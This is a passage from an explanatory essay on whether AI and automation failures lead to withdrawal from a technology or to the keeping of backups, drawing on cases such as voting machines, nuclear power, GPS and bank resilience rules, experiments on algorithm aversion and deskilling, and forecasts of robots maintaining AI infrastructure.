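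Klarna also changed course because of poor answers rather than an outage. Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, calls a related problem silent degradation. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) gives the example of a model that approves loans. The model keeps replying on time, but its decisions get worse because the applicants have changed since its training. Its measured availability could be 100% throughout.

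### How AI Impacts chose its cases

The nuclear study is part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of the harm it would do to others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, then choose a promising one to study in detail.

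AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases studied this way: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also lists about a dozen that nobody on the project has investigated, including airships, genetically modified crops and various weapons.

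This method can show that withdrawal is possible but not how common it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 serious failures lead to 10 withdrawals and 990 repairs. Withdrawals make better stories, so a researcher hears of half of them but only 1% of the repairs. The researcher's list then has 5 withdrawals and about 10 repairs, which suggests that one in three serious failures leads to withdrawal, when the true figure is one in a hundred.

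Looking only at places that rejected electronic voting would exaggerate how often automation is refused. Brazil and India vote electronically nationwide, and just over half the votes in Estonia's 2023 parliamentary election were cast over the internet. Computer scientists have criticised all three systems, but none of the three countries has gone back to paper ballots. Some withdrawals go unnoticed, because a firm that quietly stops using a bad tool has no reason to announce it. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) studies real cases in which organisations stopped designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its harms, but it starts from known abandonments, so it can't show how often organisations abandon algorithms.

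AI Impacts' definition also does not quite fit the refusal argument. An outage hurts the firm that depends on the failed machine, and a firm that gives up a machine for its own good has not resisted a temptation as the project defines it. The geoengineering and vaccine cases also did not involve people giving up something they already relied on. Scientists and campaigners blocked geoengineering before anyone could deploy it, and deliberate-infection trials have always been rare.

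*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa 2023) draws tentative lessons from the three cases about how refusals work. One is that regulators lean towards saying no, because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. Another is that limiting a technology's use slows its improvement, because builders get less practice. According to AI Impacts, American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, because safety rules kept changing and getting stricter. Refusing a technology can therefore lead to further refusal, because a technology that nobody builds stays expensive and unfamiliar.

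Korzekwa also finds that opponents keep citing famous disasters for decades. He can't tell whether the disasters cause the opposition or mainly give existing opponents a memorable example. The German exit fits both explanations.

His biggest doubt is whether the temptations were as strong as they look. A month's head start on a vaccine may be worth billions to the world, but the manufacturer might capture very little of that. He expects AI's benefits to be easier to capture than those of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to refuse.

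AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses the same cases to argue that existing institutions can hold a technology back for a long time. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a company can train and sell an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Nuclear plants take far longer to pay off, so politicians would give up more visible gains by restricting AI. The commenter accepted that a bad enough accident could still change public opinion.

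AI may help to reverse an earlier rejection of nuclear power. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that technology firms are among the main backers of an American nuclear revival, because their data centres need the electricity. It warns that public opposition could still obstruct the plants if nearby communities carry the risks and see little of the benefit. The reactors that operators plan to reopen include one at Three Mile Island, next to the reactor whose accident led Perrow to write *Normal Accidents*.

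### Cash and offline cards

Sweden and Norway are among the least cash-dependent countries, and both have taken steps to keep alternatives to online payment. Since October 2024, Norwegian law has given customers a stronger right to pay in cash in shops. The justice minister argued that cash would be useless in a crisis if nobody accepted it beforehand. Geer gives the same reason for keeping analog methods in constant use.

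Sweden has concentrated on card payments that work without a connection. Normally a shop's terminal sends each payment to the customer's bank for approval. Offline, the terminal accepts the card without this approval, stores the transaction and sends it later, so somebody has to bear the loss if the account is empty. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for making it possible to buy essentials such as food, medicine and fuel by card offline.

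These measures responded mainly to the fear of war and cyberattack, since neither country had lost its payment system for long. Sweden had a smaller warning in July 2021, when a ransomware attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the supermarket chain Coop and closed most of its 800 stores for days. Customers could not pay in cash either, because the stores needed the tills to record cash sales.

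### Navigation without satellites

Aviation authorities have kept part of the radio network that came before satellite navigation. The US Federal Aviation Administration plans to retain about 590 of its nearly 900 ground beacons, enough for an aircraft that loses GPS to navigate to a suitable airport. Tartu airport's ground-based approach serves the same purpose. In both places, aircraft still normally navigate by satellite.

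Ships and aircraft once navigated by Loran, a system of powerful ground transmitters. The United States switched off its transmitters in 2010 to save money. In 2018 Congress told the government to build a ground-based backup for GPS timing within two years, subject to funding, but the deadline passed without one. Britain ended its service in 2015 after neighbouring countries closed theirs, and in 2025 it announced money for a new version. Both countries could easily save money by cutting the old system while GPS worked well, just as the firm could by cutting its clerks once outages became rarer.

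The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then resumed in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could disable GPS. The new course was only about three hours long, so the fallback required little training, but it is unclear whether officers could use it under pressure.

### Resilience rules for British banks

All of these fallbacks last only if somebody decides to keep them. British regulators have tried to make such decisions compulsory for banks. A bank must identify its important services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest or most extensive disruption it could allow. It must also show that it can stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. Shelby notes that these duties already cover AI whenever an important service relies on it.

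The rules don't require a human backup, so a bank can meet its tolerance with a second automated system. If that system is different from the first and independent of it, it may well work better than paper. Such rules make failures less harmful but don't necessarily preserve any jobs.

Shelby argues that a bank can count human staff as its fallback only if they are on the payroll, still competent and regularly practised. Otherwise he calls the fallback "fictional". His example is a bank that adds an AI assistant to a staffed contact centre, which is safe at first, but the bank will be tempted to shrink the centre until it can no longer handle the calls. Klarna faces the same temptation. Shelby's framework is a proposal, and he offers no data on how many banks' fallbacks are fictional.

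A single bank can't fix a fault at a supplier that every other bank also uses. A 2023 UK law therefore lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the October 2025 cloud outage, which affected numerous financial firms, as a demonstration of the risk. Officials responded with more supervision, and nobody proposed that banks leave the cloud.

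The first four suppliers came under the regime on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names them as units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The regulators' rules, which Bank of England (2024) explains, include these duties:

- Within 12 months of designation, the supplier must map the people, technology and other firms that each critical service relies on, so that it can find single points of failure.
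- It must test and approve every change beforehand, plan what to do if the change causes an incident, and keep monitoring it afterwards.
- It must manage risks from its own suppliers, and its tests should include the failure or insolvency of an essential one.

Suppliers must also set a maximum tolerable level of disruption and rehearse their emergency plans with a sample of client firms, according to Celent's *Operational Resilience*.

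The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 is a hard test of the second duty. Microsoft was designated in the same month that it began installing the faulty fix, and a few weeks of monitoring would not have revealed the defect. A plan for quickly reversing an old change might have shortened the outage. But the regime covers only services that matter to the whole financial sector, and the Treasury did not say in its announcement whether email is one of them.

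### Do the rules reach AI companies?

As of mid-November 2026, the rules on critical third parties reached AI companies only indirectly. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a second round of designations brought the total to nine. It added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply financial data, software and payment services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list.

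Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell access to AI models through their clouds, and a fault in a designated cloud service could stop the models that run on it. Oversight of the cloud might therefore make those models more dependable, but it would not cover a model developer's own mistakes, such as an update that makes every bank's assistant give worse answers at once.

Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026 that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* quotes the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, as saying after the first round of designations that "there may come a time" to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers, though the law sets no maximum. A reporting scheme that starts in March 2027 should give regulators better information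 about which suppliers banks share.

### What separates withdrawal from fallback

| Case | Failure or fear | Available substitute | Who decided | Cost of retreat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting computers | Proof that tampering was possible | Paper and pencil | Government | Slower counting | Withdrawal |
| German voting machines | Voters could not check the count | Paper and pencil | Constitutional court | Slower counting | Withdrawal |
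| Paperless voting in the US | Missing votes, nothing to recount | Paper ballots and scanners | States and counties | New equipment | Fallback |
| German nuclear power | Disaster abroad | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | Government | Billions of dollars a year, more deaths from pollution | Withdrawal |
| Japanese nuclear power | Disaster at home | Imported fuel | National and local authorities | Trillions of yen a year at the peak | Withdrawal, partly reversed |
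| Klarna's customer service | Poor quality | Newly hired agents | Management | Wages | Fallback |
| Payments in Norway and Sweden | Fear of attack or a long outage | Cash, offline cards | Norwegian parliament, Swedish central bank | Handling cash, some bad debts | Fallback |
| Aircraft navigation | Interference with GPS | Ground beacons | Aviation authorities | Upkeep of beacons | Fallback |
| US Navy navigation | Fear of losing GPS | Sextant | Navy | A few hours of teaching | Fallback |
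| British banks' suppliers | Outages at shared suppliers | Left to banks and suppliers | Parliament, Treasury, regulators | Testing and compliance | Oversight |

None of the withdrawals followed an ordinary breakdown. The Netherlands and Germany stopped using voting machines that had worked on election day but that nobody could fully trust, and Germany closed reactors that were running normally. Where people feared a service would stop, they arranged another way to keep it going. This counts against an objection based on outages, bugs and neglected maintenance. Ten hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but the electricity and AI records also show people putting up with interruptions.

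The lasting withdrawals also had a substitute that could do the whole job immediately. Any adult can mark a ballot with a pencil, and other power stations could supply Germany's homes. A modern fleet cannot keep its schedule with sextants, and Norway's shops could not move all their sales to cash overnight, so in those cases the old method could only be a backup.

Cost separates the cases less clearly than one might expect. Germany paid billions to withdraw from nuclear power, but it did so through a single national decision, so no domestic company could undercut the others by keeping a reactor open. The Netherlands faced even less competitive pressure, because countries don't compete over how quickly they count votes.

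### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

For most work that AI does in 2026, people can still take over. But a firm's ability to go back to human workers depends on whether other firms still employ people to do that work. Klarna could hire customer-service agents in 2025 because plenty of other companies still employed and trained them. If every company had automated that work ten years earlier, Klarna would have had to train its recruits from nothing, and companies could not all have suddenly gone back to human agents at the same time.

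A court or parliament can decide that people must count votes, pass sentences or supervise air traffic, and no competitor can take the business away. Most work, including accounting and advertising, has no such authority over it, so a firm that gives up automation may lose its customers to a rival. This happened with driverless taxis. After a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, while its rival Waymo went on expanding.

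Governments could force a whole industry to stop using AI, as Germany forced its power companies to stop using nuclear power. They would be more likely to do this after a frightening disaster than after a series of outages, and more likely still if organised opposition already existed. They would also have to accept the loss of output, which would be larger for AI across an economy than for one source of electricity.

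The German court's reasoning may be the best precedent for a lasting refusal to automate, because making a system more reliable would not meet the court's objection. If judges held that citizens must be able to follow a decision to imprison them or take away their benefits, an AI system whose workings even experts can't explain would fail the test, however reliable it was. Such a ruling would protect only work in which the public has a right to check how a decision was made. Engineers might also satisfy the judges by adding something that people can inspect, like the paper record some voting machines print, and the machine would still do most of the work.

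## Experiments and surveys on reactions to machine error

Courts and parliaments can ban a machine for everyone, but individual workers and customers make most of the decisions about relying on one. Their choices would stop full automation only if they gave up machines after seeing them fail and could do the work themselves. Researchers have tested both conditions, mostly in short experiments with small stakes.

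### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people stop using a statistical model after they see it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how each applicant later ranked among classmates. A model made the same predictions from the same data.

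Before the paid round, each participant saw the model's results on 15 applicants, their own results, both, or neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose the model, although it was more accurate than they were.

The same thing happened in three more experiments, with 410, 1,036 and 354 participants. Two used a different task, ranking American states by number of airline passengers, in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In the other, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain the result. The aversion also persisted under different payment rules in a fifth experiment, with 206 people.

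Algorithm aversion is the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute it to a double standard, because seeing a person's larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on that person. Of the participants who saw both the model's and the person's results, 83% saw the model do better. Even those 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

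These results support the premise that people notice and react to errors, but the conditions made it easy to reject the model. Participants could do the task themselves, and in the first experiment their own forecasts earned only 40 cents less on average than the model's. The model's errors were also easy to see, averaging about 23 percentiles. Users of a power grid that fails for only a few hours a year see far fewer mistakes.

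### The effect of slight control

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked 288 people to predict school students' scores on a maths test and told them a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share rose to 73% when they could overrule half the forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles.

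In a second experiment, with 816 people, the amount of control participants had over the model's forecasts hardly mattered, as long as they had some. The model was chosen by 47% of participants when they could not adjust it, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to either 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% when the limit was 2. Those who chose the model under the 2-percentile limit moved its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. In a third experiment, people who had used an adjustable model and learned how well it performed were more likely to choose an algorithm again.

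A company could therefore overcome some resistance cheaply by giving customers or staff an override that changes very little. If a person had to be present to use the override, the economy would not be fully automated, but that person might contribute almost nothing to output. Adjusting a forecast of someone's exam result is very different from overruling the software that runs a power station, so these experiments can't show whether an emergency switch would reassure people in the same way.

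### Preferring the algorithm

Other researchers found that people trust algorithms more than they trust each other. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise the guess. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, but some participants thought it came from an algorithm and others thought it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved:

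weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The average weight on advice was 0.45 when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would revise the guess to 152 at a weight of 0.45, and to 149 at 0.30. The team also asked other researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment, and those researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

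The two sets of findings are compatible. Logg's participants saw no evidence that the algorithm had made mistakes, and in the experiments on aversion, most people who had not seen the model perform also chose it. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors.

Logg and colleagues also found that the preference for algorithmic advice weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Workers may therefore resist automation of their own jobs more strongly than their customers do. But an employer can overrule them and may see their resistance as another reason to automate the whole job.

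Two large reviews suggest that aversion to AI depends heavily on the setting. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a mild average aversion of −0.21 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human option would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 56% of the time. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. It was stronger for robots, transport and public safety, which are relatively similar to critical infrastructure.

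MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* describes a review of more than 160 studies, which found that people preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than a person and the task did not require personal treatment. Balancing a power grid does not require personal treatment, so people's acceptance of AI for that task would depend mainly on whether they thought it did the job better. An outage could damage that belief, but only if people thought human operators would have avoided it.

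The same article points out that a recruiter may like software for ranking job applications while the applicants resent it. The recruiter decides whether to use it. Many people could dislike an automated service and have no say in whether a firm adopts it.

### Experiments with newer AI

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with AI that draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail one, three or five times. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bidding rules made it best for people to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

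If a tool succeeds nine times in ten, the chance to win 50 cents with it is worth 45 cents on average. The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each group.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value if the tool kept failing at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

More failures reduced use, but only modestly. Between the first row and the last, the value of the tool falls by 44% and the bids fall by 22%. People bid too little for the reliable tool and closer to the right price for the unreliable one. This looks more like general caution than a harsh reaction to errors. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions and may have doubted they could do it well.

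Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but found no significant difference. Their experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether people still judge machines more harshly than they judge other people.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which an error by one AI system lowered people's opinion of other AI systems more than a human error lowered their opinion of other humans. Participants seemed to think that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. If customers reason this way after an outage, they will see a rival's AI as a poor replacement for the one that failed, and doing without AI will appeal to them more. But the experiments measured opinions rather than purchases, and customers have bought more AI after real outages.

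People's opinions of a system and their use of it can also change separately. Researchers at TU Dortmund had AI agents simulate a failure in front of 261 people and then try to repair the relationship. Humanlike responses, such as apologies, restored trust about as well as explanations of the system's output, but the explanations led to significantly more continued use. A company's response to a failure may therefore affect whether users stay, even when it barely changes how much they say they trust the system.

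### Relying on a machine too much

People sometimes follow a machine even after seeing it make mistakes. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 participants to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes earlier.

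The sample was small, and participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger. Still, the result contrasts sharply with algorithm aversion. The forecasters had time to think and could do the task themselves, while the people in the smoke had to decide quickly and may not have trusted their own knowledge of the building. A real infrastructure failure could put people in either position.

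People can also become worse at checking machines as the machines improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged job applications less accurately than those with the worse one, because they put in less effort. Human oversight is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, especially when the machine is usually right.

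### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are often badly prepared to take over from a machine. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks that could not be automated, usually watching the machine and stepping in when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their attention to a screen where little happens fades after about half an hour.

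Stepping in is even harder, because an operator needs manual skill, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. All three come from running the process, so an experienced operator who has spent years only watching it may no longer have them. The emergency is also likely to be unusual, because the machine already handles ordinary problems. Operators therefore need more skill than they did before automation, despite getting less practice.

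Improving the machine makes this worse. Over a thirty-year career, an operator handles thirty failures if the plant's automation fails once a year, but only three if it fails once every ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. But a simulator can't prepare them for a fault that nobody has thought of.

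Bainbridge also observed that the first people to supervise an automated plant are usually its former manual operators. Their skills make human supervision look like a safer backup than it is, because later supervisors will never have run the plant by hand. A firm that tests its manual fallback in the first few years of automation may get an excellent result that it could not repeat twenty years later.

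Her argument is a serious problem for manual fallback, but it doesn't show that full automation would fail. If machines could handle every emergency, nobody would need the operator's lost skills. Engineers may even take the ironies she describes as a reason to remove the operator altogether.

### Colonoscopies without AI

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from Polish hospitals. Doctors who perform colonoscopies look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without this help once they were used to having it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*).

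A study compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop in the doctors' unaided detection rate. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the doctors' unaided rate before they had AI. Unless AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, this suggests that the workload or the mix of patients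 had changed as well.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching the screen less actively because they expected the software to mark what mattered. A change of habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it would still harm patients if the software failed.

### Learning to program with AI

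*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial from Anthropic, a design that is better at separating the effect of AI from other causes. In the trial, 52 programmers worked on tasks using a programming library they did not know. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The programmers who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a programmer would most need if the AI failed or wrote faulty code.

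How participants used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score well on the quiz, while those who let it write the code tended to score badly. This is weaker evidence than the main result, because participants chose how to use the assistant. The trial was also small, and because the quiz came right after the tasks, the trial didn't measure effects over a career.

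The trial and the Polish study cover different parts of the problem. Experienced workers may get worse at work they already know, and beginners may never learn it. The effect on beginners probably matters more in the long run, because everyone who learned the work before automation will eventually retire.

### Why lost skill works both ways

Loss of skill gives people a reason to resist automation early on. A hospital that sees its doctors' unaided results falling can limit the use of AI while it still has doctors who can manage without it. Later, the same loss makes it harder to reduce the use of AI.

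Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients without AI and 32% with it. Without the AI, they would miss adenomas in 4 more patients in every 100. If ten years of reliance on the AI lowered the unaided rate to 20%, while the rate with AI stayed at 32%, they would miss them in 12 more. The hospital would then have three times as much to lose by giving up the AI, although the AI had not improved. Comparing doctors with and without AI at that point would also make the AI look three times as useful, because the doctors' lost skill would be counted as a benefit of the AI.

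An outage would also do more harm after ten years, which strengthens the case for some kind of backup. The hospital could pay doctors to practise without AI, or it could buy a second AI system from another supplier. The second system would probably be cheaper if it also saved doctors' time, so the hospital's backup could make it more dependent on AI. Regular practice without AI prevents this only if somebody insists on it, as some regulators and professional bodies do.

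The refusal argument works only if people become alarmed while turning back is still practical. Falling test scores or detection rates could alarm them in time, before any disaster.

### What people say and what they do

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. But most respondents accepted AI for particular jobs. For instance, 74% thought it should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 70% said the same about detecting financial crime.

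In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Only 46% were willing to trust AI, but 66% used it regularly, so some regular users were not willing to trust it. About two thirds of the employees who used AI at work admitted they had relied on its output without checking it.

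Driverless cars are closer to an essential service, because a passenger can't take over. In early 2025, the American Automobile Association found that 61% of drivers were afraid to ride in one and only 13% would trust it. Waymo was still selling more than 200,000 rides a week by then. A company that serves a few cities can grow for years by selling only to the minority who are willing to ride. The majority's fear would matter more if it led voters to ban the cars or if the company ran out of willing customers.

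None of these surveys included a question about whether people would accept machines running the power and water supply with nobody able to take over. The answers would be hard to interpret anyway, since few people have had to think about it.

Many firms evidently live with the weekly disruptions reported in the 2026 KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, though the frequency of the disruptions doesn't show how long they lasted or how much work they stopped. Even Goldstein, who is among the sharper critics of how companies have adopted AI, doesn't recommend giving it up. He advises firms to keep using the best technology and spend as much on stability as on AI.

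### Reactions to the November 2026 outages

The outages of November 2026 alarmed many people, and some spent money in response. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, described a "panic-buying spree". Daily Sabah, citing CNBC, reported that online sales at Ready America, which sells survival kits, packaged water and food bars, had risen about fivefold within days.

These purchases are better evidence of concern than survey answers because they cost money. But a fivefold increase at one company is weak evidence about the whole country. Hypothetically, if the company's online sales rose from 200 kits a day to 1,000 a day for a week, it would sell 5,600 extra kits in a country of more than 130 million households. The report also covers only a few days, so it doesn't show whether people kept preparing after news coverage faded.

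Public explanations of the outages went well beyond the evidence. Mathis quotes *The Wall Street Journal* on "a wave of unproven theories" about hacking, and many people suspected AI. If one AI error damages the reputation of other AI systems, a failure wrongly blamed on AI presumably could too. Resistance to AI could then grow after outages that AI did not cause, and making AI more reliable would not prevent this.

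Others took the outages calmly. President Trump told reporters, "It's life." Goldstein notes that Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history during the disruption. Its new shareholders were betting their money that customers would keep paying for AI, though investors can be wrong and many hope to sell before that forecast is tested.

Buying emergency supplies is also different from refusing a technology. Refusal would mean closing an online account, going back to paper records or voting for someone who promised to limit automation. A family that stores water and food is preparing for the next failure while it keeps using the same services. With three days of supplies, it can put up with a longer outage, so the purchases may make people more tolerant of depending on those services.

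## Forecasts of when machines could maintain their own infrastructure

A family's stored food and water are enough only if somebody repairs the fault before the supplies run out. Under full automation, machines would have to do all the repairs, including repairs to the repair machines. Forster's underground society failed because its repair machines broke down and nothing could fix them.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, defines a milestone that includes machines maintaining their own infrastructure. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots it relies on, could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first it would have to keep its existing equipment running. Later it would have to mine quartz, make chips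 from it, build new power stations and perhaps prepare for solar storms.

The definition covers what machines do as well as what they could do. If AI could operate robots that maintain power stations but people still did that work, AI systems might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra doubts that this gap between ability and use would last more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is keen on new technology and lightly regulated. But the AI industry depends on electricity companies, which are usually less keen on new technology and more heavily regulated.

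Self-sufficient AI is a narrower goal than full automation, because machines could sustain themselves without cutting hair or nursing patients. Achieving it would still disprove the claim that machines could never maintain their own infrastructure.

### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*, is a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

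Lee's main reason is that he has seen robots spread more slowly than he thought they might. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they might soon be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects that once somebody builds a humanoid robot as capable and durable as a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million to 1 billion robots needed to replace people.

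Cotra put current production at about 10,000 humanoid robots a year and asked whether Lee would trust a trend of production doubling every year. At that rate, if no robot wore out, the total would pass 10 million in ten years, 100 million in the fourteenth year and 1 billion in the seventeenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. Ten years of doubling would produce enough robots by her estimate but not by Lee's, so they disagree partly about how many robots are needed.

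Cotra's forecast also allows for AI becoming self-sufficient without humanoid robots, if AI systems far more intelligent than people invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks very capable AI would probably find some such method eventually, but that it might take decades. Trials of today's robots can't show whether or when this will happen, so anyone who considers it likely should expect self-sufficient AI sooner than those trials suggest.

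### Hands

Lee doubts that robots can handle objects as well as people can. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Cotra replies that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. But she would like to know whether $100 million could buy an excellent robot hand, or whether nobody knows how to make one.

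The evidence since 2025 favours Cotra on hardware. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, the best robot hands now match or surpass human dexterity. In a laboratory, a Microsoft robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 computers. But TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) reports that Meta has acknowledged internally that robots aren't equipped for the intensive cabling of the newer GB300 systems. A robot that can replace connectors in a laboratory may still fail at similar work in a crowded data centre.

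Lee also conceded that hands might not be decisive. If robots were cheap and reliable but clumsy, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs.

### Robots that break down

Lee is more worried about durability. He contrasts a prototype that needs repairs after a few days with a human body that can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it.

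Frequent breakdowns would not by themselves prevent robots from maintaining each other. If a robot broke down after every 100 hours of work, and each repair, including making the parts, took 10 hours of robot labour, a tenth of all robot work would go into repairs. If each repair took 50 hours, half would. The robots would have no time for anything else only if each repair took 100 hours or more. Lee accepts part of this, saying that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep replacing robots that failed every week. His objection is therefore mostly about cost, which determines whether firms would ever deploy enough robots for self-sufficiency.

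Hindustan Times reports that the average price of humanoid robots from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan. There is much less evidence about durability. In October 2026 the chief executive of Figure AI said that one of its humanoids had walked on a treadmill for nine days, in a test meant to continue until something broke. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that the robot was attached to a power cable. Nine days is longer than a typical demonstration, but walking on a flat surface doesn't test the hands, and one robot isn't enough to estimate the average time between failures.

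Shorter tests can miss frequent failures. *Habilis-β* (2026) typically uses one-hour runs to count how often a robot needs human help. A robot that needed help once every eight hours on average would complete about 88% of those runs unaided.

Xiaomi says its factory humanoid raised its success rate at loading nuts from 90.2% to 98% in four months, compared with about 99% for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta* (2026) calculates that the robot would have almost eight failures in an eight-hour shift and a person almost four. Xiaomi did not disclose how often its staff had to step in or service the robot, which is the information most relevant to Lee's argument.

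Spare robots help if they don't share a weakness. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) proposes a team of robots that repair each other in space, with human intervention only as a last resort. If each of four robots is available 95% of the time and any two can do the critical repairs, the team is available

1 − (0.05⁴ + 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³) ≈ 99.95%

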